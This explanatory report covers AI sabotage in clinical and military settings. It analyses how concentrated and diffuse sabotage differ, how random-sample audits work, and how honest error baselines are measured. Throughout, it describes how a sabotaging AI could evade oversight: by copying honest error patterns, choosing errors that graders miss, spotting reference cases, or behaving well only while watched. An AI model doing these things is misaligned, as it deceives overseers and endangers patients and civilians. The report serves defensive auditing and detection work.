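# Concentrated and diffuse sabotage by AI systems in hospitals and armed forces

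## What concentrated and diffuse sabotage are, and where AI is used

An AI system commits sabotage when it acts in order to harm its assigned task, not when it harms the task through inability. Sabotage matters in hospitals and armed forces because people there already rely on AI output in decisions that can kill. A system could do the damage in one action (concentrated sabotage) or spread it over many small ones (diffuse sabotage).

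An AI system that prepares targets for an air force could commit concentrated sabotage with a single false entry that labels a crowded apartment block as a command post, with exact coordinates and a high confidence score. If an officer approved the strike, the harm could be complete an hour later. Diffuse sabotage spreads the harm over many small failures. For example, a system that reads mammograms for a chain of hospitals could deliberately miss a few cancers each month that it could have caught, all of them faint tumours of the kind that human radiologists also miss. After three years, dozens of women would have been diagnosed late, but no single scan would convince anyone that something was wrong.

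Concentrated and diffuse sabotage differ in how many actions the harm requires and how incriminating each action is when examined carefully. In concentrated sabotage, one or a few actions cause the catastrophe, and each is strong evidence of wrongdoing. In diffuse sabotage, serious harm requires many small actions, each of which could be explained as an honest mistake, meaning a wrong output from a system that was doing the task as well as it could.

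Concentrated and diffuse sabotage are the ends of a range. A system that orders drugs for a hospital might set forty dangerous doses in a month, which is too many to be a single act and too odd a pattern to pass for ordinary mistakes. The number of harmful actions also doesn't determine how suspicious each one looks. If the false target came from an old map that really did show a command post, investigators could study that one decision for weeks and find nothing that an honest system would not have done. Or a thousand copies of one system might all do something flagrant in the same minute, so that the damage is over before anyone has opened the first log. Some harm comes only from a combination of actions. A patient record that omits a penicillin allergy and an order for penicillin may each look harmless until someone reads them together.

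### Where the distinction comes from

The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) called a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, developers care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano wanted a cleaner research problem, in which developers can train on the cases that come up in practice without having to foresee every dangerous one, because no small number of decisions can do lasting damage.

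His formal version uses three quantities. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves well from then on. Let ρ be the most that any one output can change that value. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions made before training can take account of the current one. Over T decisions, the goal is a total loss of order ρk√T or less, compared with a system that behaved well throughout. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

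The total loss is the sum, over all steps, of the gap in value between the best output and the actual one, so a training method that keeps the average gap small also keeps the total small. For convex problems, in which any local optimum is also the global one, standard results on gradient descent give the √T in the bound. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and for that case Christiano gives a heuristic argument but no proof.

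By this formula, reading scans can be high-stakes, as strikes are. A strike fails the test on ρ alone. One mammogram has a small ρ, but a missed cancer can take a year or more to surface, and in that time the system may read tens of thousands of further scans. The latency k is then very large, and so is ρk. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true values U[t] when feedback on a decision arrives years later. He also thought a low-stakes setting could be unsafe. Even in a world where every large change must happen slowly, he wrote, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which humans understand, which is close to a description of diffuse sabotage.

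Low stakes is a property of the setting, but later writers on AI safety sorted failures by their remedy. They started from a simple safeguard in which people carefully review a small random share of the system's actions, say 2 percent. In an auditing failure, a reviewer looks at a bad action and does not recognise it. In a concentrated failure, the catastrophe takes so few actions, or comes so fast, that no reviewer looks in time. A lone bad action has a 98 percent chance of escaping a 2 percent sample, however good the reviewers are. Diffuse sabotage is spread over thousands of actions, so some will land in the sample, and it therefore depends on reviewers seeing the bad output and finding it ordinary. The strike that rested on an old map could get past the safeguard in either way, by escaping the sample or, if a reviewer did see it, by looking like an honest mistake.

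### Four sources of a harmful output

Nobody can tell from a wrong output alone what caused it. Training can leave a model with a goal that its users do not share, which researchers call misalignment, and the model may give a harmful output in pursuit of that goal. An outsider may have tampered with the system, for instance by planting examples in its training data or hiding an instruction in a document that it reads. The supplier may have interfered by altering an update or the system's standing instructions. The output may also be an unintended error. The first three cases count as sabotage in the sense above because the action is meant to cause harm, whether the purpose is the model's, an outsider's or the supplier's.

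*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes between misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines a mistake as a short run of outputs that directly causes harm without the system knowing that it would. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Misuse means that a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent. These categories suit a developer, but a hospital or a military command needs different ones, because the person who tampers with its system may never be a user, and the developer's own conduct is also in question.

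The DeepMind researchers expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. That forecast covers only severe harm, and a mistake is still the natural first guess for a typical wrong output in a clinic today. The researchers also note that real cases will mix these categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious outsider to help it steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

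In principle, the four sources should leave different traces. Honest errors should cluster where the task is hard. A trigger planted by an outsider should cause faults on inputs that share some unusual feature, and faults from a supplier's interference should begin with a particular update. A model with its own aims would leave the least evidence, because a capable one could copy the pattern of honest errors.

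### Current use in the armed forces

The clearest military example is Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank targets. Citing the Washington Post, it puts the number at roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how many targets were wrong or how long anyone spent on each, but checking every target properly at that pace would take a great many people.

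Kane and Chaudhry's own complaint is about testing. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic, it raised the number of AI suppliers with access to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may encourage automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Their commentary argues for a position, but the facts it cites still bear on sabotage, because an organisation that has not measured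 how often a new model is wrong has no baseline for judging a suspicious run of errors.

Far more people use AI in office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform for language models, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of 3 million. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, said on 23 September that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the whole department before it existed. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) puts the weekly figure above 2 million. All of these counts come from the department, which has promoted the platform heavily, and they do not show how much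 anyone relies on the answers.

Most of the work is routine. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the military version of ChatGPT handles unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. These tasks give little opportunity for a false target to arise. But a supply estimate that is slightly too low, or a summary that omits an awkward paragraph, could occur every day without anyone finding it unusual.

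Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, falls between those two settings. Since April it has been building AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for work that includes attacking and defending networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human currently remains in the loop for all of this work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also described a daily and weekly process of deciding which tasks the agents may do alone. The command therefore expects to relax human review as the agents prove themselves. But if an agent could tell when people had stopped watching, its good behavior while watched would be weak evidence of how it would act afterward.

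### Current use in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of devices that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model.

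Hardly any of these devices have been studied for their effect on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device cleared up to 5 December 2025. He linked 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. His total is lower than The Medical Futurist's for an earlier date, evidently because the two counted differently. A device without an outcome study may work well, but if it got slightly worse, there would be no earlier record of patient outcomes to compare against.

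Clinicians also use language models that draft consultation notes from recordings, summarise patients' files, and answer clinical questions in a chat window. The FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. If no device on the FDA's list contains a language model, then the models that American clinicians consult were not authorised as devices, and the list does not show how many there are.

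In August 2026 the agency published a non-binding discussion paper on devices of this kind. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the difficulties that the agency's paper raises. Generative systems can give different outputs for similar inputs, and their behaviour shifts when someone changes the underlying model, the prompts or the guardrails. Many run on another company's model and little is known about how it was trained, so a manufacturer may be unable to tell whether an error began in its own product. The agency was considering ordinary safety, but these features are worse for someone who suspects sabotage, because they make a suspicious output hard to reproduce and the supplier's part in it hard to trace.

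### What has happened so far

As of October 2026, there is no documented case of a deployed clinical or military AI system sabotaging its users of its own accord. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers train or instruct a model to sabotage, accidental failures of deployed systems, and similar wrongdoing by humans, along with the statistical methods investigators developed to detect it.

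AI causes harm without sabotage often enough for researchers to study it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used reports in the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which deployed AI causes harm. It found that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with how capable a model is, and that many incidents involve single-purpose systems. It also warned that safeguards aimed only at the model neglect failures of human oversight and harms caused by how an organisation fits a system into its work. An auditor who finds a cluster of bad outputs should therefore start by expecting an ordinary cause rather than sabotage.

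The lack of a documented case is some evidence that concentrated sabotage has not happened, but much weaker evidence that diffuse sabotage has not. A false target that killed civilians would probably bring an investigation, though perhaps a secret one, and concentrated sabotage by definition looks bad under investigation. Diffuse sabotage would produce no incident to report. Three of 1,357 devices have outcome studies, so a slow decline in one of the others could easily go unnoticed.

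### Statistical terms

Honest errors are always present, so much of an auditor's evidence consists of rates and probabilities. The following example uses invented numbers to introduce the terms.

An AI system reads mammograms at one hospital. Over a year, biopsies and later scans confirm 100 cancers among the women whose images it read. Those findings are the ground truth, the later or independent result that determines whether an output was right. An honest copy of the system misses 10 cancers in 100 on average. This is its baseline error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong without sabotage. A sabotaging copy misses 15 in 100. The auditor flags any hospital with 16 or more misses in the year.

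Some honest systems will cross that line by chance. If each miss is independent of the others, the binomial distribution gives an honest system a 4 percent chance of 16 or more misses. This is the test's false positive rate, the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. The saboteur has a 43 percent chance of crossing the line. This is the test's power, the probability that it flags a real effect of a given size. If sabotage doubled the misses to 20 in 100, the power would be 87 percent. If the saboteur did less harm than in the original example, the power would be below 43 percent.

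Dividing 43 by 4 gives a likelihood ratio of about 11, meaning that a flag is about 11 times as probable under sabotage as under honest error. The odds that a flagged hospital has a saboteur also depend on the base rate, which is how common sabotage is among the cases examined, so they can be far lower than 11 to 1. Nobody knows the true base rate for AI sabotage in either sector, but suppose it is 1 in 100 and the auditor tests 1,000 hospitals. Ten have a saboteur, and the test flags about four of them. It also flags about 40 of the 990 honest hospitals, so roughly one flag in eleven is real. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about one in a hundred.

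The likelihood ratio also measures how incriminating a single action is. One missed cancer has a ratio of 15 to 10, or 1.5, while each cancer the system finds has a ratio of 85 to 90, which is slight evidence of honesty. Evidence against the mammogram reader can therefore only build up over many scans. A forged entry in a targeting log would be much stronger evidence if an honest system produced one in a million runs and a saboteur produced one in ten. The ratio would then be 100,000, and anyone who read that single log before the strike would have nearly conclusive evidence of sabotage.

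## Sorting the system's decisions by the harm they allow

An auditor cannot closely examine every AI output in a hospital or military headquarters. The auditor first needs to know where a single bad output could cause a catastrophe and where serious harm would have to build up over many outputs. To find out, the auditor can list every decision the AI influences and estimate how much harm each one allows.

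### Listing the decisions

A contract describes what a system is for, but people often use its output for other things, so it is safer to trace each output to the person or machine that acts on it. A program that a hospital bought to read chest scans may also sort the radiologists' queue. It then influences both how a scan is interpreted and which patients' scans wait until the next day.

The list should include drafts and rankings, even if a person signs the final version. It should also include omissions, such as a warning system's failure to flag certain patients. Settings such as a hospital's dosing protocol need their own entries, because a single change to one can alter many later outputs.

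### Five questions about each decision

For each decision, the auditor pictures the most harmful output that the system could realistically give and asks:

- How much harm could this one output do? A score of 1 means lost time or money, 2 means that one person dies or suffers serious injury, and 3 means many deaths or fighting between states.
- Can anyone undo it? A score of 1 means at any time, 2 means only for a while, and 3 means not at all.
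- How many decisions of this type does the system influence in a day?
- How many days pass before ground truth arrives?
- How easily would the output pass as an honest mistake? A score of 1 means that a careful reviewer would suspect wrongdoing at once, 2 means that it would look odd, and 3 means that it would look like a mistake the system makes regularly.

Harm and reversibility together give a rough idea of ρ, the largest loss that one output can cause in Christiano's analysis of low-stakes settings. Multiplying the number of decisions per day by the delay in days gives k, the number of decisions made before anyone can learn from the current one. Actual counts of daily decisions and days of delay are therefore more useful than scores.

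His formula has no term for disguise, which depends on how often an honest system makes the same error. If an honest system makes an error in 1 case out of 50, the likelihood ratio for that error is at most 50, even if a saboteur would make it every time. An auditor who began with odds of 10,000 to 1 against sabotage would still have odds of 200 to 1 against it after seeing the error.

Staff should lower a harm score for human review only after someone has measured how many bad outputs the reviewer catches. They will often want to lower it simply because a person checks the output.

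### The scores for nine decisions

The table below scores an imaginary hospital group and an imaginary military headquarters. Most of the counts and delays are illustrative. The figure for releases of force is the average in Operation Epic Fury, about 340 strikes a day. The figure for target nominations comes from GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She said the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, though officers may have used far fewer.

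A decision counts as exposed to concentrated sabotage if it scores 3 for harm and at least 2 for irreversibility. It counts as exposed to diffuse sabotage if the system makes more than 1,000 decisions before ground truth is available and a bad output scores 3 for disguise.

| Decision | Harm | Irreversibility | Decisions a day | Days to ground truth | Decisions in that time | Disguise | Exposed to |
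|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion dose | 2 | 2 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 2 | Neither |
| Triage rank | 2 | 2 | 250 | 30 | 7,500 | 3 | Diffuse |
| Scan reading | 2 | 2 | 200 | 365 | 73,000 | 3 | Diffuse |
| Discharge summary | 2 | 2 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 3 | Diffuse |
| Change to a dosing protocol | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 2 | Concentrated |
| Target nomination | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 3 | Both |
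| Release of force | 3 | 3 | 340 | 1 | 340 | 1 | Concentrated |
| Intelligence summary | 3 | 2 | 500 | 90 | 45,000 | 3 | Both |
| Spare-parts forecast | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 3 | Diffuse |

Adding up the scores for harm, irreversibility and disguise would hide differences in the protection each decision needs. A release of force and a scan reading both total 7, but a release of force needs a barrier before each act, while a scan reader needs someone to count its errors over many months.

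The result depends on which thresholds are chosen. For example, if a hospital regards one avoidable death as a catastrophe, every clinical decision in the table counts as exposed to concentrated sabotage.

The result also depends on which bad output the auditor considers. The infusion row is based on a tenfold overdose, which nurses would probably discover within a day. An antibiotic dose that is 10 percent too low might take a month to show up as a stubborn infection. By then the system would have set 12,000 more doses, and each low one would look ordinary. Small errors like this need their own row, and the decisions in it would be exposed to diffuse sabotage.

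### Why the military and clinical rule fails

Decisions need to be scored individually rather than classified by institution, because the same institution makes very different kinds of decision. Military harm is still more likely to be concentrated and clinical harm to be diffuse, since a missile can kill a hundred people at once and a doctor usually treats one patient at a time.

Many military decisions resemble those in the clinical rows. If one forecast of the need for spare parts is slightly low, it does little damage, and a quartermaster can order more. But if thousands of forecasts were slightly low, half of a squadron's aircraft could be grounded when a war began, and no single forecast would have caused the shortage.

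Clinical harm can also come from a single action. Suppose an AI assistant maintains the dosing protocol for a blood thinner that ten hospitals give to 8,000 patients a year. In one edit, it raises the standard starting rate, and the share of patients who bleed seriously goes from 3 percent to 4 percent. In the 60 days before anyone notices, about 1,300 patients receive the new rate, and 13 more of them bleed seriously than would have at the old rate. Each hospital sees only one or two extra cases, which looks like bad luck.

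The bleeds are diffuse, but the sabotage is a single change to the protocol, recorded in one line of a change log. An auditor who studied only patient outcomes would have a hard time detecting it statistically, while a pharmacist who checked every protocol change could have stopped the harm on the first day. The auditor should therefore count the system's actions rather than the injuries they cause.

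Intelligence work breaks the rule in another way. An AI that writes hundreds of routine summaries a day could do diffuse harm by slightly distorting many of them, but a single false summary could also start a military operation, as one nearly did in spring 2026.

### The report on a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

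Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells the CNN story, says the report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says instead that the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of material.

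The analyst had AI rewrite this conclusion in the format of an official intelligence report, then circulated it. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's part in it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that they called the operation off after establishing that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

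All of this comes from CNN's anonymous sources, and the other outlets repeat CNN's reporting without confirming it independently. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

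These accounts don't suggest that the chatbot misidentified the cargo on purpose. But a sabotaging chatbot could have given the same answer, and an investigator would have had trouble telling the difference. Israel National News also relays one source's statement that similar AI hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false, have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Each accidental hallucination makes the next false statement look more ordinary. An intelligence summary therefore scores 3 for disguise as well as 3 for harm.

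The incident also shows why the inventory is hard to draw up. Putting findings into a standard format made a chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence, yet on its own the task seems clerical and would get a harm score of 1. The auditor therefore has to score an output by the most serious decision people could base on it, even if that decision comes several steps later.

Taken too far, this would give almost everything a 3, because even a spare-parts forecast could conceivably lead to a war. A workable limit is to follow the output only as far as the next check that draws on independent evidence. In the case of the ship, no such check seems to have happened until the aircraft were in the air. Auditors cannot assume that one exists elsewhere, either. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced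 information. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials also said the spread of AI was putting pressure on analysts to publish faster.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. An article in the same newspaper in June had estimated that nearly 200 people died, including 120 children.

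The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, describes commercial satellite images that show walls and separate entrances by about 2017. Images from the following year show bright paint, a football field and markings for children's games.

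An American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. The analyst's tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

The last chances to catch the error came in February. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left planners less time to check each one. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians. No one from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

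AI's part in the strike is disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed human error. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. They said some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. People familiar with the inquiry added that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, as Zee News reports.

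These accounts are compatible. The false label was in the database years before the war, so AI did not need to invent it. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The officials complain that people trusted the software to make a check that it did not make. Maven's maker, Palantir, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Palantir obviously benefits from that conclusion, but the officials may also benefit from putting some of the blame on software.

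The Pentagon has not released its report, so outsiders cannot check either version. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

No one has presented evidence of sabotage at Minab. The officials described an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. In the dosing protocol, by contrast, one action spread its harm over many patients. A targeting system trying to get the school destroyed could have left the old label in place and not reported the analyst's remark. Investigators would then have found an outdated entry with no sign of tampering. Target nominations therefore score 3 for disguise, even though an invented target would look far more suspicious.

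An auditor should also measure the delay until ground truth arrives as ending only when the finding reaches someone with the power to act on it. At Minab, the truth about the building was on record by 2019, but it never reached anyone who could remove the site from the target list. The table's figure of seven days assumes that the finding reaches such a person promptly after a strike. If that took six months, the system could make about 180,000 more nominations in the meantime.

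The inventory also needs a row for the decision whether to warn that the intelligence on a target is out of date. Palantir says that giving this warning was not Maven's job, but some staff relied on Maven to do it. According to Zee News, the company added tools after the Minab strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it, and a person familiar with the matter said that the tools had already found some anomalies. The tools may prevent another such strike, but they also give the system a new way to do harm by omission, because a single missing warning could lead to as many deaths as a false target and would look like an oversight.

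## Measuring the honest error rate

If an AI that reads mammograms misses 15 of every 100 cancers, the hospital can't tell whether that is suspicious until it knows how many an honest copy would miss. If an honest copy would miss only 10, the other five need explaining. No single miss is incriminating, so the main visible sign of diffuse sabotage is an error rate above the honest baseline.

If the auditor sets the baseline error rate too low, honest systems will look like saboteurs, and if it is too high, a saboteur can cause extra errors up to the size of the overestimate without standing out.

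### Finding out which outputs were wrong

An auditor can test the system on reference cases, whose answers experts have already settled. Once the cases exist, the test is quick, and the auditor can repeat it after every update. Preparing them takes expert time. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) needed 12,747 ratings from 29 physicians to cover 100 medical cases.

The answer key can also be wrong. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, the first version of the company's benchmark used an automatic rule to decide which patients needed urgent attention. Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers found some that the key marked wrong but that looked clinically right, and Cortico then audited 150 cases. A worse problem here is that a saboteur that recognises a reference case can answer it correctly. The auditor should therefore mix reference cases into ordinary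 work and keep them out of published datasets.

Double reading avoids that problem because it uses live cases. A second reader examines each scan without seeing the first answer, which roughly doubles the labour. If the second reader finds 80 cancers and the system found 72 of them, the system's estimated miss rate is 10 percent.

This estimate assumes that the two readers' misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, the system might have found 78 of the 80 tumours the second reader found, and its estimated miss rate would be 2.5 percent even if its true rate were 10 percent. A second reader from a different developer should help. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than one company's models reviewing their own work, which suggests that different companies' models share only some of their errors.

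Follow-up means waiting for the outcome, such as a biopsy or a later scan. It gives the best ground truth, but it takes a year, during which the scan reader in the earlier table would process 73,000 more scans. It can also miss errors, because women usually have a biopsy when a scan looked suspicious. A cancer that the system passed over may stay hidden until it causes symptoms, and if the auditor stops counting before then, the system will look more accurate than it is. Follow-up can also miss an error that a nurse corrected in time.

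A hospital can combine these methods by having a second reader start at once and checking both readers against biopsies a year later.

### How often medical advice could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NOHARM, from questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and altered the details to protect patients. For each case, specialists then picked ten variations that should not change the advice, which made 1,100 tasks including the originals.

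To build the answer key, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad actions in each case, and condensed the replies into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it severe.

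The current version reports tests from 2026 on 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. They made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the systems' severe errors.

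A hospital can't simply adopt one of these rates as its baseline. They describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real care. Their automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A model that fails one version of a case also tends to fail the others. Given the correlations the paper reports, the 1,100 tasks therefore provide roughly as much information as 120 to 180 independent cases.

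Separate rates for omissions and commissions may be more useful to an auditor than the overall error rate. Suppose an honest system makes eight severe omissions and two severe commissions per 100 cases. Two more errors from a saboteur would raise the number of omissions by a quarter but double the number of commissions. The added omissions are therefore harder to detect, and a doctor reading an incomplete answer sees nothing wrong on the page. The auditor should keep a separate baseline for each kind of error.

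*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it tested. Claude Opus assigned the main scores, although it was one of the six models, and it received the lowest omission score. That result could be fair, but an auditor would want a grader unrelated to the models being tested.

### Rates for other 2026 models and tasks

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer-treatment decisions and counted recommendations that were unsafe or made before there was enough evidence. GPT-5.5 made one of these errors in 20.6 percent of 1,586 guideline questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9 percent. The other seven models had error rates of 4.2 to 7.7 percent.

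GPT-5.5's results were quite different in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which recorded no hallucinations, critical mistakes or other listed errors for it in June 2026. The same evaluation had recorded two hallucinations and one critical mistake for GPT-5 the previous October. An auditor who used the stroke result as GPT-5.5's baseline in oncology would probably mistake its ordinary errors for sabotage. Keeping GPT-5's baseline after the upgrade to GPT-5.5 could lead an auditor to miss a few deliberate errors.

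Rates from real clinics are scarcer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, yet the adviser made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8 percent of visits. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The same system could therefore have a baseline of 1 percent, 7.8 percent or zero, depending on whether the auditor counts departures from guidelines, harmful advice or injuries.

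### Errors that automated graders miss

Physicians can't grade every answer, so researchers increasingly use language models as graders. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), for example, proposes a panel of models to do work that physicians did for NOHARM. Many graders follow a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested such graders by planting errors in medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. Another model inserted a single error into each answer, chosen from 13 types. A grader then scored the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric. If the rubric worked, the original would score higher.

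The altered answer usually didn't score lower than the original. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions from OpenAI, the two answers tied in 57.7 percent of pairs, and the altered answer scored higher in another 11.2 percent. Ties rose to 76.6 percent on LiveMedBench, which draws on online clinical cases, and to 89.2 percent on HealthBench Professional, which has far fewer points in each rubric.

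Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, judged whether a sample of the planted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The table compares their judgments with the HealthBench scores for seven error types.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Scores tied | Reviews that said it could change care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient to wait when care is urgent | 73% | 24% | 100% |
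| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 94% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 57% | 39% | 94% |
| Omission of a critical step | 34% | 56% | 94% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 20% | 69% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 66% | 50% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 16% | 72% | 100% |

The rubrics were worst at catching wrong doses and thresholds, which are among the errors most useful to a saboteur. All the reviewers thought such errors could change care, but a rubric can't list every number an answer might get wrong. NOHARM may have a similar weakness, since its scoring gives half credit to an answer that names the right drug at a different dose.

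The rubrics might do better or worse on natural errors than on these planted ones. The original answers may also have contained mistakes, because nobody verified them first. But planting errors is a good way to measure a grader, and the result can be used to correct a baseline error rate. Suppose a grader flags 10 percent of a system's answers, and a test shows that it catches 60 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. The true error rate is then (10 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 9 percent. If the grader caught only 20 percent of bad answers and the other figures stayed the same, the true rate would be about 33 percent.

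The correction assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. A saboteur could break this assumption by choosing the kinds of error that the grader misses.

Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results in pairs of answers with equal rubric scores. The checker selected the planted error for checking in 88.7 percent of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5 percent of those, but it also flagged claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers. A hospital could use such a checker to choose answers for a pharmacist to read, but it would be a poor way to count errors.

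### Scoring intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies face the same problem with less access to ground truth. The best evidence that they can measure their own accuracy is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts by human analysts in Canadian government intelligence reports. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts called 90 percent likely happened about 90 percent of the time. The analysts also distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones.

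The study's data include a Brier score for each forecast, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives 90 percent to events that happen 90 percent of the time would average 0.09. An AI system that quietly reported 70 percent for the same events would average 0.13. A single forecast of 70 percent would not look dishonest, but the gap in average scores would be hard to miss after several hundred forecasts.

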